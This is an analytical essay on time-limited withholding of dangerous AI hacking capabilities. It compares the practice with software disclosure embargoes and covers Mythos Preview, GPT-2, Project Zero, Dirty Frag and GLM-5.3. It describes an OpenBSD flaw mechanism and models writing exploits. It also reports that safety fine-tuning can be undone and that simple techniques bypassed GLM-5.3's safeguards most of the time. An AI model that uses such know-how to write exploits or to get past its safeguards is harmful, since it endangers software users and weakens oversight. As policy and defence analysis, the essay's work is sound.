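# Withholding dangerous AI capabilities for a limited time, on the model of software disclosure embargoes

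## What it means to withhold an AI capability for a limited time

A capability embargo temporarily restricts an AI model, or one of its abilities, to chosen recipients until a stated condition is met. The idea comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its makers privately and waits before telling anyone else, so that a fix is ready by the time attackers learn of the flaw. Since April 2026, AI developers have done something similar with whole models.

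The American company Anthropic set the pattern for this kind of withholding with its model Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. Under a programme set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to companies and nonprofits that maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The restriction was meant to give defenders time to prepare. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted them to start securing the most important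 systems before comparable models became widely available.

Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction, but said it would offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could block the most dangerous uses. On 9 June it decided that they could. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, reported that the company put Claude Fable 5 on general release and kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. It lifts those blocks in Mythos 5. The public therefore got the model while the dangerous ability stayed restricted, and in October security teams still had to apply for access to that ability.

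### Closed models and open weights

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users send requests to the model, and the developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, or cut off a customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

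Events in June 2026 showed that the developer of a closed model keeps enough control to withdraw it after release. On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because a US government directive had barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. By then it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

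Nobody could have done this to an open-weight model. Copies are on machines the developer doesn't know about, and anyone with a copy can make more. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 don't help either, because they run on the developer's servers and people who download the model can run it without them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts a safeguard into the weights, but users can undo it with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

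Weights that a developer keeps private can still leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A capability embargo therefore holds only while the developer keeps its weights secure and attackers have no substitute, such as a rival's product or an open-weight model with comparable abilities.

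### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers exchanging data over the internet tell each other which stretches of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start value about two billion away from any sensible one, which overflowed the arithmetic and made the system try to write to an invalid address and crash. The thousand runs of the model that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000.

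An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case the malformed message. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines that have it installed. Security people call a flaw with no fix available a zero-day. Once the fix is public but not yet installed everywhere, the flaw is an n-day. N-days are dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without help when given only a flaw's public catalogue number and a pointer to the code change that fixed it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the same job would take a skilled researcher days to weeks.

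The attacker also has less to do. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) compare the two jobs in *The Oracle's Gambit*. An attacker has to find the flaw, build an exploit and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. If both get the same new model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. In the paper's game-theoretic model of this race, defenders do best when they alone get the new AI first, which the paper calls a "pre-release". It reserves "embargo" for withholding a model from everyone, which leaves both sides where they were. The figures for what each side can do come from a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence for the logic of pre-release than for the size of its benefit.

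Attack and defense overlap too much for a model to be capable of only defense. Attackers and defenders both read code looking for mistakes, and defenders also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real or to test a network by attacking it. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking model. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at writing patches.

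Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding software flaws but very poor at exploiting them. On a set of since-fixed flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. The test left out the sandbox that normally confines an attack on the browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give this increase as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

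Carlini and colleagues base the case for a temporary restriction on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to find what breaks it. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a standard part of defence. The team expects language models to follow the same course, after a rough period in which attackers could have the advantage. This forecast comes from a company that sells the models, and one precedent is weak evidence. If it is right, though, a short restriction would cover the dangerous period, and making it permanent would mostly hurt defenders.

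### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The best-known precedent within AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing, so it published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have some time to discuss the implications of such systems.

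In May the company settled on the name "staged release" for publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. The last version came out in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible people found its writing, and a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda.

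Other groups had built substitutes for GPT-2 well before the nine months were over. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Then a team at Brown University rebuilt the full-size model and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that delay works as a security strategy only if the model is hard to replicate. OpenAI had already considered this in May, when it released the second size partly because many others could train something similar. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete test case.

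It reported no strong evidence of misuse. This finding is hard to interpret because it fits equally well with a delay that worked and a model that was never very dangerous. There was also little that anyone could do with the time except study the problem, because a convincing fake news story can't be patched the way a software flaw can.

### What the time is for

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues gave a fuller account of what society might do with such time. They trace harm from AI along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policy for advanced AI works on the first two links, by changing what developers build or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions, and a capability embargo is one of them. They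 call interventions on the later links adaptation, which takes the spread of the capability as given and tries to reduce the damage.

For an attack on a power grid, adaptation might mean detecting intruders better so that attacks become harder to mount (avoidance), finding and patching flaws so that attacks fail (defence), or providing backup power for hospitals and practising how to restart the grid (remedy). Society then has to repeatedly identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked.

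Bernardi and colleagues don't rely on restriction alone because it gets harder every year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. In 2022 the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release, because it gives society longer to adapt. They also want governments to encourage using the most advanced models for defence before others catch up, which is close to what Anthropic did two years later.

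Helen Toner, a strategist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and a former member of OpenAI's board, treated withholding as a question of time in her 2025 piece *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner rejects the conclusion, common among people who worry about AI safety, that the only answer to misuse is strict nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of general circulation indefinitely. She accepts the rest of the reasoning behind it. AI is getting better at coding and science, and at some point that could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people want to do such things that somebody will try. Society cannot at present reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.

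The last step is difficult because matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year. Under a policy aimed at the frontier, the most capable models of the moment, regulators have only a few enormous computing clusters to monitor. Misuse depends instead on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, and the number of people who can get hold of that ability keeps growing. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

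To show where that leads, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

Many advocates of open models stop at that point. Toner thinks this is also a mistake, because the danger remains. The alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, and Toner supports limited measures of that kind. Or researchers can forecast the capability earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps a novice, so that preparation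 starts sooner. A capability embargo only delays the spread, so it cannot recover preparation time lost to a late warning.

One reply to Toner is that the frontier still matters most, since defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have the previous one. Toner grants that this may work to some extent, as part of using the buffer. Toner also acknowledges that the strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. The essay leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, where preparing for misuse by people may not help much.

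The short buffer now looks like the weakest point. Toner wrote of a lag of months or years, and Anthropic forecast 6 to 12 months for Mythos Preview. It is also unclear how well preparation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether measures to build resilience against AI risks are effective.

### Two questions

As the time gained by restricting a capability runs out, the developer has to decide whether the restriction should end when comparable open-weight models appear and what must be done before then.

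Toner's argument suggests that the answer to the first question is yes. Once attackers can download the capability, a restriction mainly limits people who follow the rules. It also has a political drawback. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and draw money and attention away from weak infrastructure. However, "comparable" usually means comparable on some test, and the closed model may still be much more useful in a real attack. Defenders may also need more time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, and by June Anthropic was describing verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

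## How disclosure embargoes for software flaws work, and how far the comparison holds

In June 2026, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching software flaws as a bottleneck. These steps follow a procedure much older than language models, which security professionals call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The disclosure embargo is the time between the private report of a flaw and its publication. AI developers borrowed from this procedure just as security teams were rewriting its rules because of AI.

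### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw that would let an outsider take over a popular router usually starts by telling the manufacturer privately. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to confirm that the flaw is real and decide whether to accept the case, then contact the manufacturer. The 45-day countdown to disclosure starts with their first attempt at contact, so a company can't delay it by not replying.

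The manufacturer's engineers reproduce the flaw, write a patch and test it. Meanwhile CERT/CC may tell other people who can help, such as outside experts, makers of similar products, and operators of critical infrastructure it believes is at risk. One to two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends the manufacturer and the researcher a draft of its public notice, with the flaw's catalogue number. On the agreed day they publish their advisories, which explain the flaw and how to get the patch. Until users install the patch, the flaw is an n-day.

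### How long the secret lasts

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products from any company, has the best-known deadline. It gives the vendor 90 days, then publishes whether or not a patch exists. This caused fights early on, and the team added a 14-day grace period after it had published flaws that Apple and Microsoft hadn't fixed in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From 2021 it also waited 30 days after a patch came out, so that users could install it before attackers read the details. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor patched on day 47, the team published on day 77, and if it patched on day 83, the team published on day 113.

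On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now always publishes 90 days after the report, a rule it calls "Full 90". Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting after the patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and negotiating with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed was becoming unmanageable.

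Full 90 shortens some embargoes and lengthens others. A flaw patched on day 47 now stays unpublished until day 90, 13 days longer than before, while one patched on day 83 loses 23 days. Project Zero had tried the same rule once before, for nearly the opposite reason. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported that the team wanted to encourage more thorough patches and give customers time to install them. The deadline itself falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

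Project Zero phased in the cuts because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Vendors also said they might prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones from others, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. The team sets a shorter deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. Under the old rules, vendors had seven days to patch these flaws, with a possible three-day grace period. A separate Google policy still covers these cases.

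CERT/CC's deadline has stayed at 45 days since October 2000. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained at the time to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It will publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

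The companies and volunteers who package Linux for users have a much shorter limit. They share flaws on a private mailing list, linux-distros, for which Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and recommends fewer than 7. But this limit covers less work. Someone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, must report it to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before telling the list, so members only need time to package and test a patch that somebody else has already written.

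Embargoes on the list are often shorter than the limit. Openwall recorded 139 from January to October 2026, with a median length of 6.7 days. The longest, for a report that the list eventually published under the heading "AI slop", lasted almost 58 days. Its sender had asked for 90.

The list's members have argued about the limit for years. In *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (2012), its administrator, who writes as Solar Designer, pushed for a one-week limit. He argued that a short embargo leaves less time for leaks and rediscovery, and lets vendors who finish early ship without waiting for the slowest. Marc Deslauriers replied that everyone would miss the date and put users at risk. By 2023 Solar Designer conceded that even 14 days might not be enough for some flaws, especially processor flaws.

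### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

Arora, Telang and Xu gave the standard economic account of these choices in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A vendor decides how quickly to patch, and patching faster costs more. Until the patch arrives, users lose money to attackers who found the flaw on their own, and lose far more once the details are public. The vendor bears only part of those losses, through lost customers and reputation, so without outside pressure it patches later than would be best overall. A coordinator can't order the vendor to patch sooner, but it can choose the day on which the flaw becomes public.

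The vendor picks the patch day *t* that minimises *C(t) + λL(t, D)*, where *C(t)* is the cost of having a patch ready by day *t*, *L(t, D)* is the users' losses when the patch day is *t* and the deadline is day *D*, and *λ* is the share of those losses that the vendor bears. The best day for society minimises *C(t) + L(t, D)*, which counts the users' losses in full.

Suppose a secret flaw costs users $10,000 a day and a public one without a patch costs them $100,000 a day. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses, and having a patch ready by day *t* costs it $36 million divided by *t*. For simplicity, assume everyone installs the patch as soon as it appears.

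| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | day 60 | $6.0m | $0.6m | $6.6m |
| Day 30 | day 60 | $3.3m | $0.6m | $3.9m |
| Day 60 | day 60 | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m |
| Day 90 | day 90 | $0.9m | $0.4m | $1.3m |
| None | day 190 | $1.9m | $0.2m | $2.1m |

If the flaw is published at once, the vendor takes 60 days to patch it, and users are exposed throughout. If the flaw is never published, the vendor takes half a year. It won't patch before day 60 in either case, because until then finishing a day sooner would cost it more than its share of that day's losses. A deadline earlier than day 60 therefore only adds days when the flaw is public and unpatched.

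Now suppose AI makes secret flaws four times as costly, because more attackers find them independently. If patching costs the same as before, day 60 is still the best deadline, at a total of $3.0 million against $4.8 million for day 30. If the cost of patching also falls to a quarter of what it was, day 30 becomes the best choice, at $1.5 million. So in this example, faster discovery by attackers doesn't justify a shorter deadline unless vendors also become faster at patching. Project Zero's gradual schedule fits that reasoning, since vendors mainly worried that deadlines would shrink before they could keep up.

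There is decent evidence that vendors patch flaws sooner once they are published. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors were quicker than others, and all vendors were quicker with severe flaws. The study measures the effect of publication, but a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Project Zero's record is more direct evidence about that threat. In 2022 the team reported that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway.

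Eric Rescorla, cited by Landolt and colleagues, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If the supply of flaws is large enough, fixing one barely changes an attacker's chances, and the publicity may do more harm than the patch does good. A capability embargo likewise helps only if defenders can find and fix a good part of the flaws attackers would otherwise use.

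### How often two people find the same flaw

A disclosure embargo assumes that nobody else will find the flaw before the patch is ready. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how safe that assumption was and got very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built and kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. At that rate, they would find and disclose one or two of every hundred flaws during a 90-day embargo. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws from the public records of projects such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that 15 to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android alone, about a fifth were found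 again within 90 days.

Much of the gap comes from which flaws each team could observe. The private group wanted exploits that would last, so it had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so their count left out flaws that other groups had found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied heavily examined products whose makers often paid for reports, so many people were searching the same code. Their figure is probably the better guide for browsers and phones, and RAND's for obscure flaws that take rare skill to find.

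Both studies predate models that can search code by themselves. In 2026 the people who handle reports began to describe far more duplication. The Linux kernel's security team finds that flaws discovered with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day" (quoted in Pogorelec 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. He complained that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates, which reporters couldn't see because the list was private.

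Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cites a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. These accounts come from people who are overwhelmed with reports and have good reason to want a simpler process, and none of them can be compared with the 2017 estimates. They are probably still right about the direction, because when many people point the same public model at the same code, they are no longer searching independently.

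### Shorter embargoes, and some projects with none

Several projects responded by cutting the time or giving up secrecy altogether:

- CPANSec (2026), the group that handles flaws in Perl's public code library, decided in April to halve its default embargo from 28 days to 14. It noted that many in the field consider a flaw that AI can find to be effectively public already.
- The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now ask for reports of low and medium severity in public. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to do something similar, since they are drowning in reports.
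- Anthropic will cut its own deadline on 1 January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. It keeps a seven-day limit for flaws under attack and will negotiate where a fix can't be quick, as with critical infrastructure.

Anthropic gives two reasons for its cut, which match the two changes in the worked example above. The old policies assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely, and Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds. It disagrees with Project Zero about severity. Project Zero sets one deadline for everything it reports, because severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it, whereas Anthropic gives the most severe flaws the least time. In terms of Arora, Telang and Xu's model, Project Zero considers the probability that a secret flaw gets out, and Anthropic seems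 also to consider the harm to users if it does.

The Linux kernel project went furthest. If someone reports a bug they found with AI, the fix now goes through the ordinary public process, while the code that triggers the bug goes privately to the maintainers. According to the kernel's guide, "keeping it private would protect nobody". Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, had been tempted by the same conclusion in April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he also worried about a kind of leak that older policies didn't have to cover. Maintainers now use chatbots to write patches, and if chatbot companies train on those conversations, the flaw may turn up in answers to other users.

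Fox (2026), writing for the Linux company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. A public fix also gives attackers a clue, and in May 2026 such a clue helped break an embargo within hours.

### Dirty Frag

At the end of April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told the Linux kernel's maintainers about two flaws that he named Dirty Frag. Together they let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine running nearly any version of Linux in use. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim also sent patches to the networking developers' mailing list, which is public. This was normal practice.

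On the afternoon of 7 May, Kim sent the details and a working exploit to linux-distros and proposed a five-day embargo. It ended after four hours because somebody else had published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim consulted the maintainers and, at their request, published everything. The Record's *Dirty Frag* quotes him as writing, "No patch or CVE exists," meaning that distributors had nothing ready to ship and the flaws had no catalogue number yet. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patches or workarounds out by the next day, while several other distributors were still working on theirs.

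Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* traced the leak to a developer called Trevor, who had been studying a related flaw and recognised the problem from public code changes rather than from the private list. "Anyone can read code commits," he said. A week later, members of the list planned another embargo of nearly six days for a kernel flaw but ended it after three and a half hours.

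Something similar had happened with Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws for which Project Zero made an exception to its deadline. The companies involved kept them quiet for about seven months, a long time for so many people to keep a secret, and planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, which were part of the fix, and began to guess the reason, so the companies published six days early.

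### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Embargoes on software flaws and on AI capabilities are broadly similar, but they differ in ways that affect how long a capability embargo should last and what should end it.

| | Disclosure embargo | Capability embargo |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The technical details of one flaw | Usually nothing about the model's existence; the developer withholds its use |
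| Who can fix the problem | The vendor, then the users who install its patch | Nobody can remove the ability, but thousands of software makers can fix flaws it would find |
| Who sets the deadline | The finder or a coordinator, under a published rule | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
| Whom the deadline pressures | The vendor | The defenders, and the developer's own business |
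| What ends it early | A leak, an attack or a second finder | Stolen weights, a rival's release or a comparable open-weight model |
| What remains afterwards | Machines without the patch | The ability, and every flaw that nobody has fixed |

The most important difference is that nothing removes a capability the way a patch removes a flaw. Once everyone has installed the patch, knowing about the flaw no longer helps attackers, and the embargo is no longer needed. A model that can find flaws will be just as good at finding them when its restriction ends, including in next year's software.

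Defenders can still fix many of the flaws the model would find in today's software. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model will find fewer easy targets in the browser. How much this helps depends on Rescorla's question of whether the supply of flaws is small enough to deplete.

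Under a disclosure embargo, one party is responsible for fixing one flaw, and anyone can check at the deadline whether the patch exists. The recipients of a restricted model have to find the flaws first, and each flaw they find in somebody else's code then needs its own disclosure embargo. A capability embargo therefore contains hundreds or thousands of disclosure embargoes. While only selected defenders have the model, a flaw that no weaker model can find is fairly safe from rediscovery. When an open-weight model of similar strength appears, all the unpatched flaws become easier to find at about the same time. Reporting a flaw before then isn't enough, because the maintainer also has to have fixed it and users have to have installed the fix.

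The pressure works differently too. Project Zero's deadline is credible because the team doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill and has published unfixed flaws before. An AI developer sets its own date and can move it. It loses sales while it waits, but it may also gain by selling exclusive access to a few large customers. In Arora, Telang and Xu's terms, the vendor also does the coordinator's job. The outside pressure comes from competitors, whose release dates the developer doesn't control.

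A developer could directly copy Project Zero's practice of giving advance notice. Project Zero announced its 30-day deadline more than a year before it takes effect, so that vendors would rebuild their processes in the meantime. If a capability embargo has no stated end, defenders outside the chosen group have no similar date to plan around. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was a rough substitute, but nobody had to act on it.

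The settled practice in software security is to end an embargo when someone else publishes the secret. Openwall's rules release members of linux-distros from silence after "substantially complete publication by others", and Project Zero may publish once the details are out. Kim likewise published the details of Dirty Frag after they got out, because attackers already had an exploit and defenders needed to know what to block. The same reasoning supports ending an AI restriction when comparable open-weight models appear.

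A published exploit reveals the embargoed secret itself, whereas an open-weight model is only a tool similar to the one being withheld. Software security also has rules for partial publication. If a fix is already public but doesn't look like a security fix, Openwall sometimes allows the embargo on the details to continue. It also lets a reporter publish the description of a flaw first and hold back the exploit for up to 30 days, and suggests matching the delay to how long others would need to write one. AI developers are trying to do something very similar, except that they have to estimate how long others will need to build a similar model.

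## Deciding whether a time limit suits the capability

Before a developer estimates how long others will need to build a similar model, it has to decide whether the extra time would help anyone. A capability embargo is worth considering when the capability passes three tests:

- The model can really do the dangerous thing, and earlier models couldn't.
- Defenders can use a few months to make people safer.
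- Attackers don't already have an equally good substitute.

Nearly all the safety frameworks that AI developers have published set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Crossing such a threshold is evidence of how dangerous a model is, but not of whether a delay would help. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, for example, nobody could do much with the time except study the problem.

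The test about substitutes depends on what the same paper calls marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model adds little if attackers can download an equally capable one. A good substitute may become available within months, so the developer has to repeat the test for as long as the restriction lasts.

Whether a time limit suits a capability depends mostly on how long the remedy takes. Maintainers can often fix a software flaw within days or months. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, and biological weapons have no equivalent of a software patch.

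### Software: how good was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model Mythos as dangerously good, and many people suspected it of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many hacking tests and had launched without causing a disaster. Even Rob Wiblin, whose 80,000 Hours podcast had put out an explainer video that critics found alarmist, described himself in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* as "50/50" on whether they had been.

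*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that the argument had treated as one.

The evidence for a jump in exploit capabilities is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

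The sceptics saw less of a difference partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the project's partners got a much stronger one in April. Many of the tests were also too easy by then, so both models scored near the maximum. Later, harder tests showed a difference between them. On a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10.

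These tests are still somewhat easier than attacking real systems. One of the newer benchmarks, ExploitGym, switches off the standard protections that real systems have. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems, and left testing on networks with active defenders to later work. But OpenAI soon made a similar jump, so Anthropic's marketing doesn't explain the first one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows GPT-5.6 Sol far above the trend on the same index as well. The security firm Irregular found that this model discovered new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while trying to solve a benchmark.

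The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

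Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. The maintainers of curl had already run several AI scanners over their code when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

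The curl result casts some doubt on the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely good at finding flaws, but it is encouraging for defenders. It suggests that a thorough search can leave few findable flaws in a project, something Rescorla doubted. Curl is only one project, though, and it has been checked unusually well.

The difference between the two skills also affects whom the restriction hurts. Attackers need working exploits, and withholding Mythos Preview denied them its skill at writing exploits, where it was furthest ahead. Defenders outside the chosen group could still look for flaws with public models. They mainly went without the model's ability to prove that a flaw was real, which cuts false alarms and saves maintainers' time. This loss matters to volunteers overwhelmed by reports, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

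So in April the capability passed the first test on exploits, and maintainers had work they could finish in months. It kept passing the third test for about five months. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark and trailed well behind it on another.

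Z.ai tried a short embargo. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners got access during that time. Two weeks matches the linux-distros limit for patches that already exist, but it isn't long enough to find flaws, write patches and get users to install them.

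### Cryptography: a remedy that takes years

The encryption that protects web traffic, bank transfers and software updates relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the most widely used ones, so NIST, the US standards agency, has standardised replacements based on different mathematics. Organisations were already slowly adopting this post-quantum cryptography when AI gave them another reason to hurry.

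On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

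The companies are therefore withholding both their knowledge of particular weaknesses, which resembles a disclosure embargo, and the models' ability to find more, which is a capability embargo.

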